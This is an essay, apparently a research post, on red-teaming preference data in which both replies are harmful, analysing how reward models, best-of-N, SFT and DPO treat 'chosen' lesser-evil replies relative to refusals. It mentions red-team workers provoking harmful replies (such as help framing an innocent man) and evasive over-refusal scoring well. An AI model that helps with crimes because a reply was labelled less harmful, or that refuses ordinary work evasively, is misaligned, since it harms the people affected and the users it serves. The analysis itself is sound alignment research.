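The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares only options that are genuinely available, so a harmless karate chop doesn't make other force unnecessary for someone who can't do karate. Arguably, declining was likewise unavailable to the model that wrote the replies, since it had only weak safety training. But what a model is able and inclined to do is exactly what the developer is trying to change. The same entry has a case closer to the developer's position, in which a man under attack destroys his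 own Taser and then can save himself only by shooting the attacker dead. Parry and Frowe doubt that he meets the necessity requirement, though they report a dispute over whether the killing might still be permissible. In Anthropic's set-up, the developer decided to show only two replies from a weakly trained model. The worker had no part in that decision and did nothing wrong by choosing one.

A better objection is that declining can do harm too. Someone who is going to inject a drug tonight regardless of the reply may be worse off after a refusal than after imperfect safety advice. Whether an act is necessary depends partly on how likely the alternatives are to work. If breaking an attacker's arm has only a 10% chance of saving the victim and killing the attacker has a 90% chance, killing can still count as necessary. Similarly, a reply that carries some risk could be the best one an assistant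 can give, and approving it would then be correct. But the label is the same here as in the murder case, so a model can't use it to distinguish the two.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a lesser-evil justification requires people to act or only permits them to. Frowe has argued that people with such a justification must nearly always act on it, because they must minimise harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Critics answer that the reasons for and against acting are often only roughly balanced. The bystander might then be permitted to divert the trolley when it threatens five or six people, but required to do so only when it threatens many more. The same disagreement applies to whether an assistant with only two harmful replies available must give the less harmful one or merely may. Neither view supports reading the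 label as approval of that reply, since both concern people who have no harmless option. If the assistant can refuse, Frowe's requirement to minimise harm would usually favour refusing.

### How choices depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen made a more general argument about inferring values from choices. In an example from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993), a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding a second apple reverses the guest's choice between taking an apple and taking nothing. Standard rules of consistent choice forbid this, because a third option isn't supposed to change the order of the other two. Yet the guest is following a sensible rule about not taking the last apple. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking outside it, to the chooser's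 objectives, values or norms.

Critics have answered that the inconsistency comes from describing the options carelessly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, and a guest can rank them differently without contradiction. This is a good answer, but it means that a record of a choice has to include the other options. A preference pair does, since anyone who reads both replies can see that neither is a refusal.

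An ordinary ranking can describe a rater who would prefer a refusal to both replies, with the refusal first, the milder reply second and the worse reply last. Without the refusal, the rater picks the milder reply, so the rater doesn't need a rule like the guest's. Sen's argument also raises the possibility that adding a refusal would change the order of the two harmful replies. A vague half-answer might seem the safer of the two when there is no refusal, but evasive beside a clear one. The rater might then prefer the other reply because it is open about the risks. Researchers could test this by adding a refusal to pairs that raters have already judged.

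Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives two more reasons for caution. People's preferences may depend on the process of choosing, and people may have to choose before they have made up their minds. Both apply to Anthropic's interface. Because each click also steered the conversation, a worker planning the next attack might have clicked on the reply that offered the better opening, even if that reply was slightly less harmful than the other. A worker who had reached no view still had to click on one of them. Anthropic's filter for the weakest preferences would have removed some of these clicks, provided the workers admitted their doubts. For the clicks it missed, the label doesn't reliably show even which reply the worker thought was less harmful.

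### What people do when they may decline to choose

Dhar (1997) argued that consumers are more likely to put off choosing when the options are similarly attractive. If raters behave the same way, they would mostly use a "can't decide" button for close calls, whether both replies were good or both were bad. The button would miss a pair in which both replies help with a crime but one is plainly worse. To flag that pair, raters would need a button marked "neither is acceptable", which records whether the replies are acceptable rather than whether the choice is difficult.

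Buying a camera is also very different from judging harm, but experiments on driverless cars come closer. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, people decided whom a car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. For example, the car could stay on course and hit a child or swerve and hit a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let participants answer that the car should treat the potential victims equally, and found that people preferred this option. They concluded that adding up forced choices may not show how people want such cars to behave.

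One of the Moral Machine researchers' two replies, according to *How morally egalitarian are we?* in the science magazine Cosmos, was that the appeal of equality depends on how it is worded. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version of this objection, that people liked the equality option only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study with modified wording and 843 participants, people still preferred equality.

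The researchers' other reply was statistical. Participants who thought that a car should ignore age could ignore it in their own answers, and if enough of them had done so, age would have had no effect in the results. The researchers admitted that nobody could state this preference directly, but their point is sound. Enough forced choices can reveal indifference, because indifferent people split evenly, but they can't reveal in this way that people reject both options. Raters who find both replies unacceptable, but one clearly worse, will favour the same reply as raters who are quite happy with the better one.

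In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey on similar dilemmas, participants could tell the car to swerve, tell it to continue, or answer "no preference". They chose "no preference" in nearly one in five scenarios. When they stated a preference, they tended to save more lives and to save people who were obeying the law, as participants in the Moral Machine had. So the forced choice seems to have captured these broad priorities but hidden how often people had no preference. The researchers couldn't find any feature of the scenarios that explained when people would answer "no preference", so it would be hard to correct for the missing option afterwards.

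These results only partly apply to chatbot replies. In the driverless-car dilemmas, somebody dies whatever the car does, so neither "treat equally" nor "no preference" avoids harm. But a rater comparing two replies about framing a homeless man can easily imagine a harmless third. The share of raters who would reject both replies could therefore be far higher than one in five, though we can't estimate it from the car studies.

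### Does it matter that workers picked the worse reply?

Anthropic's red-teaming workers clicked on the more harmful reply. If picking the worse of two things is not simply the reverse of picking the better, asking them to click on the less harmful reply would have produced different data. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported an experiment in which the two choices were not simply the reverse of each other. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues describe and repeat that experiment in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021).

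Shafir gave people pairs of options in which one had striking good and bad features and the other was unremarkable. Some participants had to choose an option and others had to reject one. In a child custody case, 64% of those awarding custody gave it to the parent with the striking features, but 55% of those denying custody denied it to the same parent. If rejecting were the reverse of choosing, these figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir argued that this happens because people look for good features when they choose and bad features when they reject.

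In red-teaming, this would matter most for replies that mix good and bad, such as a stern warning followed by detailed instructions. A worker looking for the more harmful reply would notice the instructions, so the mixed reply would be labelled "rejected", while a worker looking for the less harmful one would notice the warning and might label the same reply "chosen".

The replication gives little reason to expect this. Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plan in advance and gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems showed effects similar to the original, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect. The average effect size was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in Shafir's results, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In the custody case, 54% chose the parent with the striking features when asked to award custody, and 48% chose that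 parent when asked to deny it, which is close to what simple reversal predicts. A large earlier project, Many Labs 2, had also failed to reproduce the custody result.

The new data fitted another explanation better. The psychologist Douglas Wedell had proposed in 1997 that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. In one of the lottery problems, 85% picked the more popular lottery when asked which to choose, but 67% kept it when asked which to reject. In a problem about political candidates, the figures were 91% and 71%. The wording changed the size of these majorities, but the same option came out ahead either way in all seven problems with two options. Even in Shafir's figures, the custody case was the only one of the seven in which the majority switched.

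If picking the more harmful reply works like rejecting, Anthropic's labels may be somewhat noisier than labels from workers who picked the less harmful one. The analogy is loose, though, because the worker judges a reply worse but also selects it and continues from there. Shafir's participants could also weigh any feature they liked, whereas the workers had been told to look at harm, so their attention was less likely to shift with the wording. Bai and colleagues saw workers get confused when they had to provoke harm and then click on the milder reply, which is a more concrete reason to care about the instructions.

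### In defence of the comparison

A "less harmful" label has the advantage of being explicitly relative, and it records differences in severity that a verdict of safe or unsafe would lose. Those differences are useful because no developer can count on a model never to fail. Training on them can teach the model to fail less badly, which it couldn't learn from replies all marked "unsafe".

Comparisons also avoid the problem that some raters are stricter than others. If a strict rater gives two replies 1 and 2 out of 5 and a lenient rater gives them 3 and 4, they still agree on which reply is better. Even so, absolute ratings were a practical alternative in 2022. Bai and colleagues mention that Google's developers had used them instead of comparisons to train LaMDA, a dialogue model. A rater can give both kinds of judgement, which measure different things.

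"Chosen" means only that the rater found a reply less harmful than the other one. Readers of the data who forget the comparison may take the label as approval, which is the "illusion of choice" that the data's auditors described.

Training can also drop the comparison. A model that imitates the chosen replies is trained only on the winner of each pair, without the reply it was preferred to. Methods that use both replies keep the comparison, but they can't represent "neither" unless the developer adds that option, as some researchers have done with reward models that can reject every reply.

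## What does a reward model learn from two harmful replies?

A reward model learns from comparisons, but it gives every reply a score of its own, and it is tempting to read a high score as approval. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. Under this rule, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

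P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies to it, and r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives A. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split between raters. If they differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring reply, and if they differ by 2.2, it predicts 90%.

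Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to about 0.1 when the chosen reply scores 2.2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.3 when it scores 2.2 points lower.

A small difference in harm can produce a large gap in scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: each reply has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. On this reading, the gap reflects how reliably raters agree. If nearly everyone can see that one plan for a crime is slightly less bad than another, the scores will be far apart.

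### The missing zero point

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores. If we add 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt, the fives cancel, and neither the predictions nor the loss changes. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that a reward model's "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt".

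To see what this means for a both-harmful pair, take a mild harm M, such as the reply that hesitates before helping to frame a homeless man, and a severe harm S, such as the reply that adds a second killing. Suppose raters favour M nine times in ten. The gap must then be ln 9, or about 2.2. Now add a refusal, which none of the raters saw. Since only gaps matter, we can set the refusal's score to 0 and measure the other two from there. Here are two sets of scores that a reward model could end up with:

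| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Score of M | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| Score of S | −1.2 | −6.2 |
| Score of the refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted share preferring M to S | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted share preferring M to the refusal | 73% | 2% |

Both sets fit the raters' choices equally well, but the first ranks M above refusing and the second ranks M far below it. RLHF on the first set rewards an assistant more for helping to frame somebody than for declining, while RLHF on the second rewards it more for declining.

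The lesser-evil label therefore doesn't teach a reward model whether M is acceptable. The model has to learn where a refusal ranks from some other source.

### What decides where the refusal lands?

The obvious source of this information is other pairs. If raters had also compared the refusal with M and preferred the refusal 98% of the time, that result would rule out the first set. Comparing the refusal with S would work too, because the gap between S and M is already known.

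But direct links like these are rare because, as Sun and colleagues note, a reply usually appears in only one comparison. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between chatbots, where 130 models had been through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison per reply is too few to estimate each reply's score separately, as can be done for the models in Chatbot Arena.

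A reward model computes the score from features of the text, so it can score a reply that nobody has compared with anything, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's strength from its line-up and budget. If refusals beat harmful replies on many other prompts, the model can learn to score refusals highly and apply this to the murder case.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a score is a weighted sum of features. M and S both help to frame an innocent man, so this feature adds the same amount to both scores and cancels when they are compared. The model can learn only from the differences between the replies, so the pair doesn't teach it how bad it is to help with a crime. M hesitates and S makes a further false accusation, so training raises the weight on hesitation and lowers the weight on false accusations.

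A refusal is arguably more hesitant than M and accuses nobody, so training on this pair could raise the refusal's score even though neither reply is a refusal. In another pair, the milder reply might have won because it was shorter or because it was gibberish, and the effect on refusals would then be different. Real reward models are neural networks whose features interact, so the cancelling is only approximate. Still, it seems wrong to assume that every lesser-evil label teaches the model to favour compliance.

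Anthropic's harmlessness data contains refusals. The auditors' sample implies about 5,000 acceptable chosen conversations, and in many more the assistant failed to give a usable answer. When a reply that doesn't answer is chosen over a harmful one, the reward model learns that not answering is better. Bai and colleagues thought that "I can't answer that" would probably score very well on red-team prompts. They saw this as a problem because such a reply is easy to learn and hard to improve on.

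Training on the helpfulness data has the opposite effect, since a refusal is seldom the more helpful reply. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. They trained on both kinds together, so their model had to learn which preference to apply based on the prompt.

Measurements on other reward models show how far apart the results can be. *RewardBench* (2024), a test suite for reward models, includes pairs in which one reply refuses a dangerous or offensive request and the other complies. It also has harmless requests containing words that might trigger a refusal, such as "kill", where the reward model should prefer the reply that answers:

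| Reward model | Prefers refusing dangerous requests | Prefers refusing offensive requests | Prefers answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93% | 83% | 42% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18% | 21% | 95% |

UltraRM-13b ranks the harmful reply above the refusal about four times in five, as in the first set of scores. *RewardBench* describes it as a model focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety, which is enough to explain this result. Its training data included comparisons from Anthropic, but it also included other data, so the result doesn't show that the "less harmful" labels caused this ranking. The table does show that reward models trained on preferences can rank refusals either above or below harmful replies.

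Developers who want a meaningful zero can build one by scoring a refusal explicitly. In their work on Anthropic's harmlessness data, Wang and colleagues called a reply "good" if it would beat a canned response such as "I can't answer that". For each prompt, they subtracted the canned response's score from the reply's score. In an experiment on helpfulness, training went worse when they used zero as the reference for every prompt than when they used the raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly advises that a safety filter needs an extra calibration step before it can use a reward score as a probability. Comparing replies with a canned refusal works only if the reward model scores refusals sensibly; with UltraRM-13b's scores, most harmful replies would count as good.

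### Do the scores track harm?

Bai and colleagues have some evidence that a reward model's scores reflect whether a reply is harmful in absolute terms, even though comparisons don't fix a zero point for the scores. They used Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of a few thousand conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot and each chatbot reply was labelled harmful or not harmful. Their reward model scored the first chatbot reply in each conversation. It gave significantly lower scores to the replies labelled harmful, even though other chatbots had written them and the model had never trained on absolute labels.

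This result is encouraging and fits the idea that features carry over from one prompt to another. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harmful and harmless replies answered different messages. Nasty messages tend to get nasty replies, so a preference model that gave lower scores to every reply to a nasty message would also pass the test. A lower average for harmful replies also doesn't show that a harmful reply scores below a refusal of the same request, which is what matters for training.

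*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by comparing replies to the same prompt in HH-RLHF. It examines two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 marked each of the 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features, including whether each text was harmless, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature was worth in the models' scores.

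Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The estimate compares texts within a pair, so the missing zero point can't distort it. A gap of 2.09 points amounts to a prediction that 89% of raters would prefer the harmless text. Eloquence added 0.81 points after training, so it would offset less than half of the penalty for a harmful reply.

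Pairs in which GPT-4 marked both texts as harmful contribute nothing to the 2.09 figure, because a feature shared by both texts cancels out, as it does in training. The reward model evidently learned to reward harmlessness from the pairs with one harmful text and one harmless text, and the both-harmful pairs in the same data didn't prevent this.

After training, the reward model still gave the higher score to the "rejected" reply in 26% of the pairs it trained on. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the human label and the later one no longer did. Disagreements with the label were more likely when the chosen reply had bad features, such as being sexually explicit or manipulative, and when the rejected reply had good ones, such as being harmless. GPT-4's judgments tended to match the reward model's. Among pairs where GPT-4 found a difference between the replies, it agreed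 with the human label in 86% of those where both reward models also agreed with it, but in only 34% of those where both disagreed.

Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", which implies a fault. Some of it probably is a fault, but a reward model that ranks a quarter of the pairs against their labels may often be correcting mistakes, given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their own workers. When both replies in a pair are harmful, reversing the label would only mean ranking S above M and would not change the refusal's rank.

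Near-identical replies are another source of disagreement. GPT-4 rated the two replies as equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of the pairs, and the reward model typically gave both a score of about −1. Training does not make zero the line between acceptable and unacceptable replies, so these negative scores do not mean that both replies failed. *RewardBench* likewise found few reward models whose scores centre on zero.

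### Choosing the least bad draft

The effect of the missing zero point is clearest in best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N replies, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which reply scores highest, so the system returns that reply whether it is excellent or only the least harmful of a harmful set.

How often this happens depends on the prompt. If 10% of a model's drafts for a prompt are harmless, the chance that all 16 are harmful is 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19%. If 1% are harmless, the chance is 85%. Best-of-N is therefore good at removing occasional failures but much less effective on prompts where the model nearly always fails.

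In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method with real red-teamers. At each turn, they drew 16 replies, ranked them with a harmlessness preference model, and showed the worker the two least harmful. Workers found this assistant the hardest to break of the four types tested. The researchers suspected that it was often harmless because it was evasive, which suggests that the preference model ranked evasion above compliance when the 16 replies included both. But some conversations scored very low for harmlessness. In one, the assistant went along with a harmful request at first and began to object only as the conversation got worse.

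The reply the worker didn't pick was labeled "chosen", so a harmful reply could be preferred twice, first over 14 discarded drafts and then over the other reply in the pair.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a properly tuned version of Best-of-N is optimal under mild conditions when success is measured by win rate, which is how often the returned reply beats another in a comparison. They are right that this measure suits the way developers train and test reward models, but a win rate has no zero point either. If all of a model's replies to a prompt are harmful, the mildest one still has a perfect win rate against the others.

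### Letting the rater reject everything

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) add a third option to each comparison, rejecting all the replies, and train the reward model on this choice as well. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had let annotators mark that neither response was valid, but its makers used those marks only to discard pairs.

The method comes from the economics of consumer choice, where a shopper can always leave without buying anything. Rho and Lee fix the score of rejecting everything at 0. For two replies A and B with scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted choices are:

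P(choose A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The 1 in each denominator is e^0, the contribution of the reject option. Adding a constant to R(A) and R(B) now changes the predictions, because the reject option stays at 0. The two sets of scores from the murder example no longer fit the same data:

| | First set (+1.0 and −1.2) | Second set (−4.0 and −6.2) |
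|---|---|---|
| Choose M | 68% | 1.8% |
| Choose S | 7% | 0.2% |
| Reject both | 25% | 98% |

In both columns, raters who pick a reply favour M by nine to one, but the share who reject both replies shows which column is right. A positive score means that raters would choose the reply over rejecting everything more than half the time, and a negative score means the reverse. The standard can vary with the prompt, since people may tolerate more in a poem than in a medical answer.

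Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews, not on safety. They fine-tuned a very small language model (Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters) to write positive reviews, then gave it the openings of negative ones and had it write two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a true score between −1 and +1, and anything above 0 counted as acceptable. They simulated the choices instead of using human raters, adding random noise to both scores and to the reject option's 0 and recording whichever came out highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

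They first used this reward model for ordinary best-of-N and counted "false acceptances", cases where the winning draft scored above 0 but was unacceptable. The count rose from 104 with a single draft to 210 with 32, because taking the highest of many scores favours drafts that the reward model has mistakenly scored too high. On a prompt where good drafts are rare, each further draft is mostly another chance for a bad one to be overrated.

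The number of bad winners that a check against zero would miss doubled, but that doesn't mean users would have seen twice as many bad reviews. The average true quality of the winners rose with more drafts. With 32 drafts, 387 winners were unacceptable, and the reward model gave 177 of them negative scores. Ordinary best-of-N would return those 177 too, because it ignores the sign of the score.

Their remedy is to raise the score threshold as the number of drafts grows. They chose prompts on which the model almost never wrote anything acceptable, measured how high its bad drafts could score, and used those scores to set thresholds of 0.60 after 16 drafts and 0.75 after 32. The system writes 16 drafts and stops if the best one passes the first threshold. Otherwise it writes 16 more and applies the second. If no draft passes, it can decline to answer.

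| With up to 32 drafts | Ordinary best-of-N | Raised thresholds | Threshold fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Share of accepted replies that were bad | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Share of acceptable winners accepted | 95% | 66% | 95% |

False acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63, but the system also rejected about a third of the winning replies that were fine. The counts in each column come from 2,000 cases, although the study's text gives 1,000 prompts. The last column shows the same two-batch procedure with the threshold left at zero, which took 22% less time but let through slightly more bad replies than ordinary best-of-N. The reject option makes a threshold meaningful, but the 70% reduction came from setting it well above zero.

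All three columns use the same reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better this model is than one trained without the reject option. The test was also easy, because the simulated raters behaved exactly as the formula assumes and sentiment is far simpler to score than harm.

The formula may not fit real raters so well. It assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the other options' shares of the choices. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this fails for text, where two replies can be nearly the same. Suppose 60% of raters would accept either of two near-identical replies and 40% would reject both. The 60% split evenly, so each reply gets 30% of the choices against 40% for rejection, and its score is ln(30/40), or about −0.3. The reward model would mark each reply as unacceptable although most raters accept it. If raters had seen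 one reply alone, it would have scored ln(60/40), or about +0.4. Rho and Lee acknowledge the assumption and call it tolerable for their setting. In HH-RLHF, where many pairs are hard to tell apart, the assumption would make the reward model too strict, which is a safer error than being too lenient when judging harm.

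## What does training directly on such a pair change in the model?

SFT and DPO train the assistant directly on the pair, without a reward model. Duan and colleagues argue that DPO therefore leads a model to mimic harmful chosen replies. SFT does train the model to imitate them, but because DPO uses a different loss, its outcome depends on factors the pair doesn't determine.

### SFT copies the winner

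For one pair, the SFT loss is:

loss = −ln π(chosen | x)

Here π(chosen | x) is the probability that the model answers the prompt x with the chosen reply. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write that reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely, so reducing the loss makes the reply more probable. The formula doesn't include the rejected reply. Training on the mildly harmful reply M therefore has the same effect whatever M was compared with, and the "less harmful" label ends up training the model to imitate harm. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, making M more probable takes probability away from other replies, including refusals.

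Imitating the chosen replies can still make a model safer on average. In the earlier release of PKU-SafeRLHF, about two thirds of all replies were unsafe, compared with 47% of the chosen ones, so a model that had been writing replies like those in the dataset would become safer by copying the chosen replies. That improvement comes from pairs in which the chosen reply is safe. When both replies to a prompt are harmful, the model learns to give a harmful reply.

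### DPO widens a gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the other loss. With the prompt left out for readability, it is:

loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where s(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) compares a reply's current probability with its probability before training, so s(y) starts at 0, becomes positive if the reply gets more likely, and becomes negative if it gets less likely. The strength parameter β sets how much a given change counts. With a high β, a small change is enough to fit the label, so the model stays closer to the reference. The DPO loss is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss with s(y) in place of the reward model's score.

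The gradient of the loss tells us how each training step changes the model:

step ∝ β × σ(s(rejected) − s(chosen)) × (∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected))

The term ∇ ln π(chosen) is the adjustment to the model's parameters that raises the chosen reply's log-probability fastest. DPO adds that adjustment and subtracts the corresponding one for the rejected reply. The σ term is a weight that starts at one half, moves towards 1 if the model ranks the rejected reply higher, and shrinks towards 0 once the chosen reply is far enough ahead. At that point the pair has almost no further effect, whether the two replies have become more or less likely.

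### Three models that fit the same label

Suppose an assistant, asked to help frame somebody, refuses 30% of the time, gives the mild harm M 40% of the time and the severe harm S 30% of the time. Raters favour M over S nine times in ten, and β is 1. The DPO loss is lowest when s(M) exceeds s(S) by ln 9, which means the ratio of M to S must be multiplied by nine. The ratio starts at 0.40 to 0.30, so M must end up twelve times as likely as S. The loss depends only on this ratio, not on how often the model refuses.

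| | Refuses | Gives M | Gives S | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| DPO fit with many refusals | 90% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 10% |
| DPO fit with unchanged refusals | 30% | 64.6% | 5.4% | 70% |
| DPO fit with few refusals | 2% | 90.5% | 7.5% | 98% |
| Best SFT fit | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100% |

All three DPO fits have the same loss because DPO, like the reward model, measures only the difference between the two replies and has no zero point. SFT has only one best fit, which never refuses because the model learns to copy the winning replies, and these are M 90% of the time and S the other 10%.

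Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call DPO's problem "likelihood underdetermination", meaning that the loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both replies shift by the same amount. Rafailov's team had shown that a similar freedom is harmless, because adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt, refusals included, leaves the optimal model unchanged. But the loss on the pair also allows a shift in M and S alone, which changes how often the model refuses.

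Most real pairs have one label rather than a poll of raters. The loss then keeps falling as M becomes more likely relative to S, however large the ratio gets, and it still doesn't depend on how likely the model is to refuse.

### What settles the refusal rate?

Training starts from a particular model and moves in small steps, and this determines which of these fits it reaches. The simplest case is a model with a separate adjustable number for each kind of reply. Each DPO step then raises M's number, lowers S's by the same amount and leaves the refusal's alone. By the time M is twelve times as likely as S, M's weight has tripled and S's has fallen to a third. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the result is 75% M, 6% S and 19% refusals. Refusals have dropped from 30%, even though their number never changed, because M gained more weight than S lost.

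The result depends on the starting model. If the model had begun with 5% M, 65% S and the same 30% refusals, the same training would have raised refusals to 45%. The model would still give S more often than M, by 33% to 23%, because DPO measures change from the reference model, not which reply is now more likely. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, and add that both replies can lose probability while their ratio moves in the intended direction.

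Real models don't store a separate number for each reply, so making M more likely also affects texts that resemble it. As in the reward model, the effects of features that M and S share roughly cancel, leaving the effects of their differences. If refusals share M's hesitation and gain as much weight as M does, they end at 41% in the original example. If they lose as much as S does, they end at 7%. Refusals would have to gain far more weight than M to reach 90%.

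Guo and colleagues show that part of DPO's loss holds the model near the reference, and that the usual version computes this part only on the labelled replies. They propose removing the ambiguity by computing it on every possible reply. The best solution, where one exists, would then multiply the probability of every unseen reply by the same constant, that of the preferred reply by a larger number, and that of the dispreferred reply by a smaller one. With M still twelve times as likely as S, this would limit refusals to between 7% and 41%.

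The refusal rate is then no longer arbitrary, but the remedy creates a problem for pairs in which both replies are harmful. It treats an unseen refusal as neutral and M as better than neutral because M beat S, so training always makes M more likely relative to refusing. This turns "less harmful than S" into "better than a refusal", a judgment no rater made.

### When both replies lose probability

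In the fit with 90% refusals, M falls from 40% to 9% even though it is the chosen reply. Falls like this are common in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call them likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss improves while the chosen replies become less likely on average. The rejected replies fall even further, so the probability must go to text outside the pair. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on held-out test data.

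Razin and colleagues produced this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it would make a certain statement. In the steepest drop, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. The reversal was temporary: after five training steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 the gains had gone almost entirely to variants of "no" with a leading space or different capitalization.

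They explain that DPO moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. When the answers are similar, much of the representation of "No" cancels out, and words that happen to align with the remainder become more likely, whatever they mean. For longer replies, the team derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations and trained models on groups of 512 ordinary preference pairs. The more similar the replies in a group were by this score, the more the probability of the chosen replies fell. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other didn't predict this drop. Both-harmful pairs are likely candidates for displacement because their two replies often convey much the same thing, as the auditors of HH-RLHF noticed.

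Displacement might be welcome when the chosen reply is only the lesser evil. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the replies that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning. But if the chosen reply helps to frame an innocent man, benign displacement replaces it with similar help, whereas a reply with the opposite meaning would be a refusal.

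A theoretical result suggests that such an outcome is possible. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss also corresponds to a second optimization problem, which keeps only the replies in the data near the reference. If some reply outside the pair should get at least as high a reward as both replies in it, every optimal solution to that problem reduces each of the two to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its starting probability. In the example, a refusal is such a reply. M could then have at most 15%, S would have a twelfth of that, and total harm would be no more than 16%. This shows that the loss permits a large shift towards refusing, but not that training will produce one.

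#### A test with pairs of non-refusals

Razin and colleagues have the most direct evidence on where the probability goes. They took two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each model write two replies to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. They always labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and when both replies were of the same type, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the only purpose of the training was to make the models refuse.

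Refusal rates also dropped when the team trained the models only on pairs with two refusals or only on pairs with two non-refusals, much as they had on the full data. The team tested these separately because more than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals, and DPO might have caused the original drop by making the rejected refusals less likely. With the non-refusal pairs, DPO made the rejected compliant replies less likely, but this did not make refusals more likely.

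This counts against the hopeful reading of displacement, but the test was small. Fewer than 30% of the prompts can have had two non-refusals, so there were at most about 110 such pairs. The team chose the winner in those pairs by reward model score, not by harmfulness, so the two replies need not have differed in anything like hesitation. On the full data, picking these winners at random gave similar results, so which reply is labeled the winner may not matter much. The team also used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, which may have made the drop larger than it would have been at a lower rate.

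One possible reason for the drop is the "squeezing effect" identified in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024). When DPO keeps lowering the probability of a rejected reply that is already very unlikely, the freed probability tends to go to whatever output was already most likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes the same pattern in programming tasks. DPO made the chosen and rejected programs and their variants less likely and the model's most likely output even more likely, while the chosen program's probability stayed stable under SFT.

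If this carries over to harm, training on a both-harmful pair would make a model that usually refuses the prompt refuse more, and one that usually complies comply more. Where Razin's models had written two non-refusals, they probably usually complied, so squeezing would predict fewer refusals.

A developer who watches only the gap between the two scores would miss this, because the gap can improve while both log-probabilities fall, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out.

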